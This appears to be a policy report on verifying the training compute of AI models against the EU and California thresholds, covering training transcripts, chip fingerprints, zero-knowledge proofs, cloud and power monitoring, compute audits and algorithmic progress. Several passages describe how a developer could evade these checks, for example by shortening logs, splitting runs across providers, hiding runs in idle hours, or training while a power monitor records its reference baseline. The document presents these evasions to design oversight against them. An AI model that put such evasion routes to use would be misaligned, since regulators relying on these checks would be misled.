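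When repeated runs match exactly, the tolerance can be zero. The two sides can then compare hashes instead of whole checkpoints. If the final hashes differ, they can find the first checkpoint that differs by repeatedly halving the search range, which takes about 14 comparisons for 10,000 checkpoints.

The method is far from ready for a large run. For GPT-2, the rounding log took about 18 megabytes for a step of 512 tokens. At that rate, the 15.6 trillion tokens used for Llama 3.1 405B would produce about 550 petabytes of logs, even if the model were no bigger than GPT-2. Srivastava and colleagues also left training across many chips to future work, and all of the largest runs are trained that way. For now, a verifier re-running part of such a run would have to accept results that differ from the original within some tolerance.

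### How many intervals to check

Repeating a whole run would cost as much as the run itself, so a verifier checks a random sample. Suppose 1% of the intervals in a transcript are false, meaning that the recorded data and settings didn't produce the next checkpoint. A random check misses them with probability 0.99, and *n* checks all miss with probability 0.99^n. For 300 checks this is 0.049, so the verifier has a 95% chance of finding at least one false interval. In general, for a false share *p*, the number of checks needed is:

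n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

The table applies this to a run of 10^26 operations divided into 10,000 equal intervals. It uses Heim and Koessler's cost estimate of $70 million for a run of that size.

| Share of intervals that are false | Checks for a 95% chance | Operations repeated | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 2.9×10^23 | $200,000 |
| 1% | 299 | 3.0×10^24 | $2.1 million |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3.0×10^25 | $21 million |

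The number of checks needed depends on the share of false intervals and hardly at all on the number of intervals. Shorter intervals therefore reduce the computation needed for checking, but the developer has to store more checkpoints. A checkpoint of Llama 3.1 405B takes about 4.9 terabytes if it holds three four-byte numbers per parameter (the parameter itself and two values that common training software tracks for it). Ten thousand of them would take 49 petabytes.

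Choi and colleagues suggest a way to store fewer checkpoints. The verifier would choose a long interval and ask the developer to repeat it, saving checkpoints closer together. The verifier would then choose one of the shorter intervals, and so on until the interval was short enough for the verifier to repeat.

At 40% utilisation, 1,000 H100 chips would take about 88 days to do 300 checks of this run. The verifier would also need chips similar enough to the developer's to keep the tolerance small.

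Random sampling works badly if few intervals are false. In the previous section's example, a developer deleted the last 800,000 of 3.8 million steps from its log. To support the shortened log with checkpoints, it would need a transcript that reached the finished model 800,000 steps early. If the rest of the transcript were genuine, only the interval that skipped the deleted steps would be false, and checking 300 of 10,000 intervals at random would have a 3% chance of including it.

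But the parameters would probably change much more across that gap than across an ordinary interval. A verifier can measure the change between every pair of neighbouring checkpoints without doing any training, then re-run the intervals with unusually large changes. Jia and colleagues recommend checking the largest changes first.

### Checking which data the developer used

Choi and colleagues looked for tests that take little enough compute to run on every interval. They trained a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on 8.8 billion tokens of web text for 18,000 steps, saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. They also examined three Pythia models, with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters, whose developers had published the exact order of the training data. The GPT-2 run took about 6.5×10^18 FLOP by the design-based formula. The EU threshold is roughly 1.5 million times higher.

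The main test relies on a model briefly memorizing text it was just trained on. Its loss on that text falls further than its loss on similar text held back from training, and the gap is usually widest at the next checkpoint. If there is no gap, the developer probably didn't train on the data it listed for that interval. The effect was stronger in larger models and weaker near the end of training, when the learning rate is low.

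The researchers simulated several kinds of false transcript:

- When a developer claimed training it had partly skipped, the memory test consistently told honest intervals from those with as little as 5% of the data missing.
- When a developer joined two different runs and presented them as one, the parameters jumped at the join, and the later model showed no memory of the text from before it.
- When a developer secretly trained on extra data, the memory test found nothing wrong, because the verifier can't test for text it doesn't know about.

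Undeclared extra data matters most for a compute threshold. The researchers added either 50% more text of the same kind or 5% computer code to a single interval. In both cases the parameters changed more than usual over that interval, and re-running it gave a result clearly different from the developer's. The researchers warn that their tests would miss a modest amount of extra data confined to a few intervals. An omission that small would rarely change whether a model is over a threshold.

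Another proposed rule would stop a developer from preparing a false dataset that leads to the same model. The software would calculate the random starting parameters and the order of the data from a hash of the dataset. Changing a single character in the dataset would completely change both, so the developer would have no efficient way to find another dataset that ended at the same parameters.

With a 1% sample of the data, the new tests use about 1.3% as much compute as the original training. The verifier would still have to re-run any suspicious intervals.

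### What a verified transcript leaves out

If a transcript passes these tests, an official has good evidence that the recorded training produced this model. But neither a transcript nor a log can rule out that the company also trained another model.

A transcript can also omit some of the compute used to make the model. Repeating a training step uses the finished training text, so it doesn't show how much compute the developer used to generate private synthetic data.

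Another gap is that Choi and colleagues' protocol doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, where the model generates training data as it trains, so the dataset can't be fixed in advance. Reinforcement learning accounted for about 40% of the operations in the earlier example near California's threshold.

### Matching transcripts to chips

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to find undeclared runs by inspecting chips. At random times, each chip would record a hash of the parameters in its memory, which serves as a fingerprint of the model it was training. Inspectors would read the hashes from a random sample of chips and ask the developer for a transcript that reproduces the parameters behind each hash. The chips would record these hashes using secure features that *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and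 colleagues, 2025) still treats as a subject for research.

A company that hid a large run would then have fingerprints it couldn't explain. Companies would also have to supply transcripts for small runs, because inspectors can't tell from a fingerprint alone how large a run was.

The sampling calculation is the same as for intervals. Suppose a company owns 100,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations per second, and spends a year on a secret run of about 10^25 FLOP. At full speed, the run needs 314 chips, or 0.3% of the total. If each chip records a fingerprint about once every ten days, Shavit calculates that inspectors would need to examine 771 chips a year for a 90% chance of catching the run within a month of its end. For a run of 1.3×10^26 FLOP, 60 chips a year would be enough.

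These figures apply to runs that reach about twice the stated size. A fingerprint proves a violation only if the chip recorded it after the run passed the limit, so the run has to continue past the limit long enough for chips to record some. To catch a run that stopped at 10^25 FLOP, inspectors would have to plan for a run half that size and examine about 1,500 chips a year.

Shavit also estimated that covering ten million faster chips worldwide at the 10^25 level would take about 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

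For the scheme to work, inspectors would need a complete list of the company's chips and a reliable test for false transcripts, which Shavit left as an open problem. Inspectors could gain an advantage by keeping some of their tests secret, so that the developer would have to submit its transcript without knowing them.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) suggests that future chips could themselves certify that nobody had used a particular set of them to train a model above a threshold. Such a certificate would not rule out a run on other chips.

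### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

All of these checks require someone outside the company to handle its data, code and parameters. Shavit proposed running them on a neutral cluster of computers that both sides trust and that is cut off from outside networks. Cryptographers have been working on an alternative, the zero-knowledge proof, which shows that someone carried out a computation correctly without revealing its private inputs.

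The developer first publishes a commitment, a code that fixes the model's parameters and training data without revealing them. Software then expresses the arithmetic of a training step as equations and produces a proof that the committed values satisfy them. A false claim has a negligible chance of passing, and checking the proof takes much less work than producing it.

Producing the proof is very slow for anything but small models. *zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) proved training steps for an eight-layer network with 10 million parameters in under a second each, using batches of 64 small images. Among the other systems compared in *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the largest network for which complete training steps were proved was an image classifier with 10.1 million parameters. Kaizen, a 2024 system, took 882 seconds (about 15 minutes) to prove each step. Srivastava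 and colleagues, who cite 22 minutes for Kaizen, trained a comparable step and audited it by repeating it, in six seconds total.

Llama 3.1 405B has about 40,000 times as many parameters as that classifier. Even if each of its 1.15 million steps took the same 882 seconds to prove, proving them one after another would take 32 years.

In 2025, researchers reached much larger models by proving LoRA, a limited kind of fine-tuning that leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied this approach to models with up to 13 billion parameters. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports that proving a step on 2,048 tokens takes about 17 seconds, or 31 seconds with twice as many added parameters. The final proof is about 4 megabytes, and a laptop can check it in under 0.2 seconds.

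At 17 seconds a step, proving 10,000 steps would take about two days. That might suit a small company that has to show a customer how it adapted a model, but 10,000 steps cover only about 20 million tokens, and pretraining uses trillions.

In October 2026, Liang and colleagues still called proofs of full training "prohibitively expensive" for models built like today's language models. Their method instead has the developer prove a finished model's loss on text that the auditor chooses after the developer has committed to the model. For 512 tokens, they estimate that the proof takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, counting the main operations.

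This order prevents the developer from training the model on the test text, and it keeps the parameters secret. But the proof doesn't cover any of the training steps. An official would still have to infer the compute from the loss, which is too imprecise for a model near a threshold.

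## Records from chips, data centres and cloud providers

If a developer trains two large models and declares only one, an official who doesn't know about the other run won't ask for its log. To find that run, an inspector has to start with the company's chips and work out what each was doing.

### How compute accounting works

Compute accounting begins with a list of every chip a company owned or rented over some period. The company's capacity is the number of chips multiplied by the hours in the period. The company then assigns every chip-hour to a job and states what kind of job it was. An auditor checks that the hours add up to the capacity and that the descriptions are true.

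Suppose a company has 100,000 H100 chips for a 90-day quarter and submits these figures:

| Use | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Declared training run | 60 million |
| Serving customers | 100 million |
| Research and tests | 30 million |
| Idle, broken or not yet switched on | 15 million |
| Total in the company's records | 205 million |
| Capacity (100,000 chips × 2,160 hours) | 216 million |
| Unexplained | 11 million |

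At 40% utilisation, 11 million H100 hours provide 1.6×10^25 operations. The missing 5% of the company's capacity is therefore enough to train a model above the EU threshold of 10^25 operations, but not one above California's threshold of 10^26.

To hide a run without leaving a gap, a company could omit some chips from the list or describe the run as something else. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) gives auditors a separate task for each case: confirming that there is no computing they can't see, and confirming that the computing they can see went where the company claims. A company could hide a run in the hours the table lists as idle. Those hours could hold another 2.1×10^25 operations, so the auditor needs evidence that the chips really were idle.

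The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from its scientific advisers, lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things inspectors could verify now or soon. But company records may not yet be suitable for such checks. CSET points out that auditors can combine a company's accounts at several banks because everyone follows the same accounting rules, and that computing has no such standard.

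Existing job records can also lack basic facts. The University of Chicago's *Value Delivered*, a page about one of its computing clusters, reports 810,100 GPU-hours for the year to date, but the cluster's software recorded that a job used a GPU and not which model. At full speed, those hours would amount to 9.1×10^23 operations on A100 chips or 2.9×10^24 on H100s.

### What cloud providers can see

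When a developer rents chips, the cloud provider already records which machines the developer used and for how long, because it needs this information for billing. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, providers also collect data on chip types, the network between the chips, power draw and network traffic. The paper rates 20 ways of monitoring or controlling chips by how ready they are, and it rates these records as usable today. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, argued that regulators should use cloud providers as intermediaries, much as they use banks to identify customers and look into suspicious payments.

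Heim and colleagues concluded that, without reading a customer's code or data, a provider could estimate how much compute a job used and tell whether the job was large-scale training or something else, such as answering users' questions. The provider couldn't confirm which data the customer trained on or whether it ran a particular safety test.

The provider can estimate a customer's training compute by applying the hardware-based formula to the chip-hours it billed. A run of 10^26 operations takes about 70 million H100 hours at 40% utilisation. One proposal in the taxonomy would have providers add up each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fixed fractions of a legal threshold. A provider might then look more closely at a customer that had used 35 million hours, half that amount. Chip-hours alone leave the total number of operations uncertain by a factor of about three, as with Llama.

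Identifying the type of job is harder. Researchers trained software on records from an MIT supercomputer, including power use, network traffic and how busy the chips and their memory were. The software recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but it would still produce many false alarms if training jobs were rare. For example, if 20 of 1,000 jobs were training and the software misclassified 5% of each type, it would flag 19 of the training jobs and 49 others. A regulator could avoid most of these false alarms by looking only at customers with tens of millions of chip-hours.

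Nobody has systematically tested such software against customers who disguise their training. The software could misclassify reinforcement learning even when the customer isn't disguising it, because a model generating attempts does the same kind of computation as a model answering users. In the earlier example near California's threshold, generating and scoring attempts took 3×10^25 operations, which a provider might mistake for ordinary use.

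Heim and colleagues describe a possible check. A customer tells its provider that it used the provider's chips to train several small models, which would not be reportable, and the provider compares this account with its records. One large run and several small ones could use the same number of hours, but the large run would keep thousands of chips exchanging data for weeks or months. If the records didn't fit the customer's account, the provider would refer the case to the regulator. Officials could also request a check when they had evidence of an unreported model, much as tax authorities audit selected returns.

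A developer could try to avoid this by dividing a run among several providers. The taxonomy repeats a calculation that the training of BLOOM, a 2022 language model that took 5.8×10^23 operations, could have been split into 58 jobs of 10^22 operations each. The jobs would still legally count as one run, but each provider would see only a small part of it. Seferis and Fist concluded in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that realistic cloud records would probably be enough to detect such splitting. But providers would have to pool those records, so Heim and colleagues want them to report in a standard form.

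Network traffic may become a weaker sign of a large training run. Startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on chips spread across continents, and in one such run, INTELLECT-1, the groups of chips exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes. It isn't clear that this method can produce models as good as the best ones.

### What power use and chip counts can show

Large data centres are hard to hide because they draw a lot of electricity and give off heat that infrared cameras can detect from a distance. Their power supply limits how many chips they can run, and the number of chips limits how large a model they could have trained.

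Suppose an H100, including its share of the server and network equipment, needs 1.25 kilowatts. A site that supplies 100 megawatts to its computers can then run 80,000 of these chips. At 40% utilisation they perform about 2.5×10^26 operations in 90 days, so an inspector who knew only the site's power supply could rule out a run of 10^27 operations in that quarter. But the inspector couldn't tell whether the site had trained two models above California's threshold or had spent the whole quarter serving customers.

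Electricity readings wouldn't reliably reveal a training run either. A run of 10^25 operations over 90 days would occupy about 3,250 of those chips and use 4% of the site's power, which ordinary changes in customer demand could easily hide. A run the size of BLOOM's would not be noticeable, because that run averaged about 150 kilowatts (3,600 kilowatt-hours a day), or 0.15% of what this site supplies.

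Measurements closer to the chip reveal more. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a coil outside the chip to record the current flowing into a GPU for 23.4 hours. During that time, the GPU alternated between idling, answering queries and training models. Kimpson fitted a statistical model only to the permitted activities, idling and answering queries, so that it would flag anything unlike them. It flagged at least 99.9% of the short periods containing training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways.

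Kimpson then ran the model as a continuous monitor. It caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with declared work, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. The taxonomy had noted in April that no published study gave a false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use. At the same rate per chip, 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. Inspectors could ignore isolated alarms, since a large training run would set off thousands at once.

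The method depends on a reference recording that contains only permitted work. If the operator secretly trains a model while the inspector makes the recording, the monitor treats training as normal and can miss it later. Kimpson's monitor also looks for training on chips that shouldn't be doing any. On chips permitted to do a declared run, it would need some way to tell that run from an undeclared one.

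These measurements cover only data centres that the inspector knows about. The 2023 US duty to report large clusters would have given officials a partial list. A fuller list could come from chipmakers, because fewer than two dozen factories in the world could produce advanced chips in 2023. According to the taxonomy, a registry that tracks each chip from factory to disposal is achievable in the near term, and there is no technical obstacle to inspectors visiting data centres to count chips.

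### What chips can record about themselves

Current chips have some of the functions needed to produce a signed record of their own activity. The taxonomy describes these functions on Nvidia's H100 and compares them with what a regulator would need.

| Function | State in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Counting operations, memory accesses, data transfers and power use | On the H100, but designed for finding faults |
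| Proving a chip's identity with a secret key built in at the factory | On the H100 |
| Checking the chip's built-in software at start-up and signing a report on its state | On the H100, designed for cloud security |
| Estimating a chip's location from how fast it answers a signal | Possible in the near term with software |
| Keeping a count of operations that the owner can't alter | Needs research and development |
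| Signing a record of which training the chip carried out | Needs research and development |

The H100 can count operations and sign a report, but a signed count is only useful if nobody can change it before it is signed. The chip's owner can access the counters through the chip's built-in software. According to the taxonomy, adapting the counters would be the cheapest option and the weakest against an owner who wants to cheat. The H100's security features protect cloud customers from one another but don't stop the owner from physically tampering with the chip.

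Designers have proposed two stronger approaches. One spreads thousands of small security circuits across the chip, each with a usage allowance that falls as the chip works. If each circuit used 40,000 transistors, 10,000 circuits would take up 0.5% of an H100's transistors. The other approach puts the AI chip in a sealed case with a second processor, which monitors the chip's instructions and data and could sign a statement of how much compute a run used. Nobody knows yet how much this design would slow the chip down.

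An H100 can also isolate a job so that even the machine's owner can't see or alter it. This would let a developer prove facts about its training without revealing the model. In 2025, researchers reported that this feature did not yet work for jobs spread over several GPUs, as all large training runs are. They also reported that Nvidia had suggested adding such support to its next generation of GPUs.

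The taxonomy cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure chips of this kind, and that it would take another four years for enough of them to be in use. If work began now, enough would be in use between 2032 and 2034. Developers could keep training on older chips in the meantime.

Even a perfectly secure counter would include customer queries, failed runs and calculations repeated to save memory, all of which the EU excludes from the training compute that developers must report. The total across a company's chips would set an upper limit on its training compute, and someone would still have to assign the operations to jobs.

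Some researchers propose putting monitoring equipment around existing chips, so that new ones aren't needed. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) describes how a cluster's operator could show an auditor that no undeclared work ran on the cluster. The auditor checks that the operator couldn't have tampered with the evidence and that the operator's claims are consistent. In *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, the operator commits to its records, and the auditor then picks a random sample and tests it, partly by repeating the calculations. The records would list each time a model processed data and the hardware it ran on.

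These systems are meant for treaties between hostile states. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* proposes that any evasion should be either very likely to be caught or too small to matter, a standard that would also suit a reporting threshold. For example, a regulator enforcing a threshold of 10^26 operations can ignore a hidden run of 10^23.

### The Dean and Larsen audit

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), which the AI Futures Project published in November, sets out the most concrete recent plan for compute accounting. The four-step plan is meant to let companies prove that they have slowed down by moving chips away from research that makes AI more capable.

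First, the company records every job in a database, with its size in GPU-hours, the type of chip and the time. For a research job, it also records the owner's name, the code and datasets, and links to any other jobs or AI agents that the job started. For work that serves customers, it records the account, the model, the number of tokens and whether any of the output went into training. It also keeps the text of the exchange, unless it has promised the customer not to.

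Next, the company converts hours on different chips into a common unit, such as hours on an H100, and sorts the jobs using both AI and human judgement. Work counts as "capabilities" research if it helps at all to make models more capable, even if it also improves safety. Such work includes training, experiments, producing or filtering data, and the company's own use of models for any of these. The company also estimates how much of its capacity was idle.

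In the third step, the company publishes the share of compute that went to each use, perhaps every two weeks. In Dean and Larsen's invented example, 64% goes to capabilities research, 19% goes to customers and 7% is idle. The company also explains its method, estimates its error rate and lists any discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve. It describes about 30 projects from outside capabilities research, chosen at random but with larger projects more likely to be picked. If a disguised training run used 10% of the compute outside capabilities research, 30 draws would have a 96% chance of including it. If it used 1%, the chance would be 26%.

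Finally, an outside auditor verifies the disclosure. Dean and Larsen suggest that companies first put these reports in their SB 53 safety frameworks, where a false report could expose a large developer to a penalty. Companies would later make the reports in financial filings or under a law with stronger penalties.

The plan doesn't require a training total for each model, but an auditor could calculate one from the database. For a reinforcement-learning run, the auditor would have to combine two categories, because the plan puts the attempts a model generates under internal use and other training work under research. The auditor would also have to convert GPU-hours into operations using each job's utilisation.

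Dean and Larsen argue that auditors could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies had strong reasons to cheat. This is a forecast for a system that companies haven't built yet. They assume it would include measures beyond the four steps, and they don't consider the four steps alone robust enough to verify a slowdown. They wrote on their blog that they had published quickly and were "not very confident in any given detail" of the proposal.

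An error of 6% would matter little for their main purpose. They compare a company that uses 66% of its compute for capabilities research with one that has cut this to 20%, and an auditor could easily tell the two apart. Checking compliance with a reporting threshold requires much more precision. If the 6% is a share of a company's total compute, a company running 134,000 H100s for a year at 40% utilisation could fit a run of 10^26 operations within the error. For the EU threshold of 10^25, about 13,000 chips would be enough. This audit would therefore be least able to rule out an undeclared run at the largest developers.

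### Confidentiality, cost and company-owned data centres

Developers object that these records would expose trade secrets and customers' data. Heim and colleagues reply that cloud providers already hold the relevant information. Regulators could see usage totals on request, while the details stayed confidential unless an investigation or court case required them. This answers the objection well for billing records, but less well for Dean and Larsen's database, which would show an auditor the code and data behind a company's research, even though the public would see only percentages and short descriptions.

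Cryptography might eventually reduce the conflict. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a system in which a company commits to a model and then proves that a given answer came from it. Anthropic says such proofs could help check limits on the pace of AI development. An auditor could use them to confirm that work listed as serving customers produced answers from the stated model, but not to find out what else the chips had done.

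Heim and colleagues argue that providers already collect most of the records for billing, and that the rules would affect only customers whose jobs cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. Heim and colleagues propose spot checks for less risky work and continuous monitoring only for riskier work. The Dean and Larsen audit would cost more, because a company would have to log and classify every job and pay someone to check the results. Developers of the largest models can probably afford that, but it would be harder to justify requiring it of every company with a large cluster.

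Companies that own their data centres are the most difficult case because no outside provider bills them for computing. Heim and colleagues would treat such a company as its own compute provider, with the same duties to keep and verify records, so that it couldn't escape the rules by calling its computing internal. The company would still be checking its own records, however. Renting chips doesn't always ensure an independent check either, because some developers have close commercial ties to their cloud provider. For company-owned sites, an inspector would have to rely more on chip makers' sales records, electricity meters and visits.

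### Use by regulators

As of December 2026, no regulator is known to have used compute accounting to check a developer's declaration. Companies collect several of the necessary records for other reasons, but nobody combines them for this purpose.

EU energy rules already require one of them. Operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment must report their installed power and energy consumption. At the 1.25 kilowatts per chip assumed earlier, a 500-kilowatt site could run 400 H100s, which would perform about 5×10^24 operations in a year at 40% utilisation. A smaller site with H100s would therefore need more than two years to reach 10^25, although newer chips that do more work per kilowatt could get there sooner. AI officials could use the energy reports as a first list of sites where a reportable run might have taken place.

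## Capable models below the threshold

Suppose an inspector uses all the records described so far to confirm that a developer trained a model with exactly 9×10^25 operations. The inspector then knows the developer's duties for this model under California's law, but not how capable the model is.

### What Anthropic disclosed

On December 4, 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that outsiders generally overestimate the compute the company uses to train Claude. Most of the Claude models it had released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier, as IT之家 reported. Some took considerably less. McCandlish attributed many recent capability gains to better algorithms. He expects capability to rise faster as AI does more of the algorithm research, even if training runs hardly grow.

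The figures include post-training, as backslashN noted, so an omission of reinforcement learning can't explain why they are low.

Anthropic did not name the models, publish a total for any of them, or explain which operations it counted. The counting method could determine whether a model near the threshold exceeds it, especially if Anthropic generated private training data for that model. The EU counts the compute used to generate such data, while California's law doesn't mention it.

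Some of these models may also have learned from larger ones. In a reply to backslashN, Nesov guessed that one of the Opus models had learned partly from Mythos, which may have exceeded 10^26 operations. If both guesses are right, Anthropic needed a run above the threshold to produce a model below it, and a company without its own large model would find the result harder to repeat.

McCandlish concluded that a 10^26 threshold on its own can miss capable models, and that regulators should also consider what models can do and how much AI is speeding up research. He gave the Hugging Face break-in as a case the threshold had missed, although the California official who ruled on it did not give compute as the reason.

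Anthropic had called 10^26 FLOP a starting point when it supported California's law. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June, Anthropic (2026) proposed covering developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. McCandlish expects the lower compute threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do, though he acknowledged that Anthropic can't see their numbers.

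### How fast the compute needed for a capability falls

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much less training compute developers need each year to reach the same capability. At a rate of 3× a year, a model that took 9×10^25 operations to train last year would take 3×10^25 today.

Researchers commonly estimate the rate in two ways. One is to pick a level of capability, list the models that reached it, and measure how quickly the smallest compute total on the list falls. The other is to fit a statistical model to the compute, capability and release dates of many models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects estimates of both kinds, including those by Ho and colleagues (2024), Scher (2025), and Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses both methods. The last column of the table shows how long the compute needed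 for a given capability would take to fall tenfold at each central rate.

| Estimate | Method | Fall per year | Range | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Both | 3× | 1.5× to 64× | 2.1 years |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Statistical model | 3× | 2× to 40× | 2.1 years |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main result | Statistical model | 6× | 2× to 50× | 1.3 years |
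| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, direct result | Comparing models of equal capability | 10× | 2× to 400× | 1 year |
| Scher | Comparing models of equal capability, then judgement | 20× | 2× to 200× | 9 months |
| Epoch AI | The author's judgement | 10× | 2× to 50× | 1 year |

Only the last row is meant to cover all training compute, including post-training. Its range is an 80% interval, and the author stresses that the guess could easily change.

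Direct comparisons are unreliable because so few models have both a known compute total and a comparable score. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well, and used roughly a fifth of the compute. This gap more likely reflects differences between the two companies' methods than a month of ordinary progress, which at that rate would cut the compute needed for the same performance by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million, in a year. Some statistical models have a related weakness because they assume that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Epoch AI reports Whitfill's objection that this assumption could make one estimate of progress as much as nine times too fast.

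Experiments point to slower progress. Between 2019 and 2025, Patel and Han measured gains of 12-fold from data and 3.7-fold from models, which multiply to about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9× a year. At 10× a year, the gain would have been a million-fold. But their runs were tiny and left out post-training. They also argue that research on model design was valuable mainly because it made much larger runs possible, a benefit that a measure of compute saved doesn't capture.

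Part of the gap may come from scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM design. According to Epoch AI, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3×10^16. Extrapolating the trend to 10^23 gives a gain of over 20,000 times, although the experiments stopped at 10^18. On this account, most of the measured progress came from the switch to transformers and the better balance of parameters and data found in the Chinchilla study. Both changes save more compute as runs get larger, so a developer with few chips would gain much less from them.

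The leading companies' records don't settle the matter either. After OpenAI published its losses, a METR staff member quoted by Mowshowitz said that better use of compute, more than extra compute, appeared to account for a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) gave a less dramatic explanation for the sudden fall in loss, which was that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary research and spare compute all at once. If so, some of the improvement came from larger runs.

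*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* gives compute thresholds more support. The study examined thousands of publicly released models and found that models trained with the same amount of compute can have very different capabilities. Yet the best performance reliably achievable with a given amount of compute stayed stable over time for most tasks, with the notable exception of mathematical reasoning. A compute total would then be a poor predictor of a model's capabilities but a fairly good upper limit on them. The study can't show whether that limit also holds for companies that keep their methods and models private, and Anthropic's disclosure is a reason to doubt that it does.

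Together, the estimates support a fall of at least about 2× a year, and quite possibly several times more. They don't support the specific figure that a law would need to lower its threshold automatically by a fixed percentage each year.

### How long a fixed threshold keeps its meaning

If developers need *g* times less compute each year, a capability that takes C operations today will take this many after *t* years:

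C ÷ g^t

Take the threshold of 10^26 operations that the United States set in October 2023. No model on the market had reached it, so it marked a level of capability that officials had not yet seen and wanted to examine. Three years later, the same capability would take:

- 1.25×10^25 operations at 2× a year
- 3.7×10^24 at 3×
- 10^23 at 10×.

Even at the slowest of these rates, a developer could reach the 2023 level with an eighth of the threshold compute, without reporting anything. At 3×, the model would also be below the EU threshold. The 10× result warrants caution because it implies that about $70,000 of computing would be enough to reach that level, at the price Heim and Koessler used. Some of the progress behind such high rates comes from models that learn from larger ones, and the total excludes the compute used to train the larger models.

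In June 2026, Anthropic proposed a threshold of 10^25, a tenth of the 10^26 set about 2.6 years earlier, in 2023. The cut offsets progress of about 2.4× a year over that period. If the true rate was 3×, the proposed threshold was already too high to catch everything that 10^26 was meant to catch in 2023. At 10× a year, a tenfold cut offsets only one year of progress.

Cheaper training also lets more developers reach a given capability. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calculates that if the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 each year, a model that needed 10,000 H100 chips in 2022 would need about 1,000 in 2024. The paper also says that the computing a dollar buys grows by about 1.3× a year. Together these trends cut the cost of a given capability by a factor of 3.9 each year, so a $70 million model would cost about $4.6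 million two years later. This assumes that the later developer knows the methods, which the leading companies try to keep secret.

A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that by the end of 2028, 165 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP and 81 would exceed 10^26. Many of these models would be ordinary by then. Epoch AI notes, though, that capabilities recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute, and if that continues, these projections will be too high.

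Correcting these two errors means moving the threshold in opposite directions. A regulator worried about a specific danger, such as help with biological weapons, has to lower the threshold as training becomes more efficient, because the danger stays the same however many models pose it. A regulator that wants to examine only the few strongest models has to raise the threshold as the largest runs grow. The laws don't make clear which aim they serve. The EU defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which suggests a focus on the strongest models, while California defines catastrophic risk in terms of deaths and damage, which suggests a focus on specific dangers.

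### The argument over compute as a sign of capability

In 2024, the computer scientist Sara Hooker made the best-known case against compute thresholds. She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes rapidly, so thresholds written into law are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*).

That paper sets out three ways a model can be more capable than its training compute suggests: it can use more compute when it answers a question, it can learn from a stronger model, and it can be fine-tuned, which can change it a great deal while adding little to its total training compute. Heim and Koessler, who defend thresholds, cite estimates that improvements made after pretraining can be equivalent to a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute.

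OpenAI's o3 shows how large the effect can be. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that o3 had a capability score of 149, compared with 127 for the older GPT-4o, although their pretraining loss was about the same. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. A regulator who counted only pretraining compute might have seen no difference between the two models. The laws in force also count reinforcement learning, but the total would still leave out the compute o3 uses to reason when it answers users.

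*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that this extra computing could lift a model trained below the threshold to the level of models above it. The effect has limits, because a model may plateau. A GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times the usual computing per answer might not be able to make good use of most of it. Adding this computing to the legal total would be difficult, since the same model would then be above the threshold for one customer and below it for another. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) makes a broader criticism, that governments were writing laws on the assumption that larger pretraining runs lead to more advanced AI just as companies were turning to other methods.

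Defenders of thresholds accept much of this. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) calls them a simple but imprecise way to pick out models for capability tests, reporting and incident monitoring. Heim and Koessler replied to Hooker that the critique described the laws inaccurately, since they mostly use compute as the easy-to-apply first filter that Heim and Koessler recommend.

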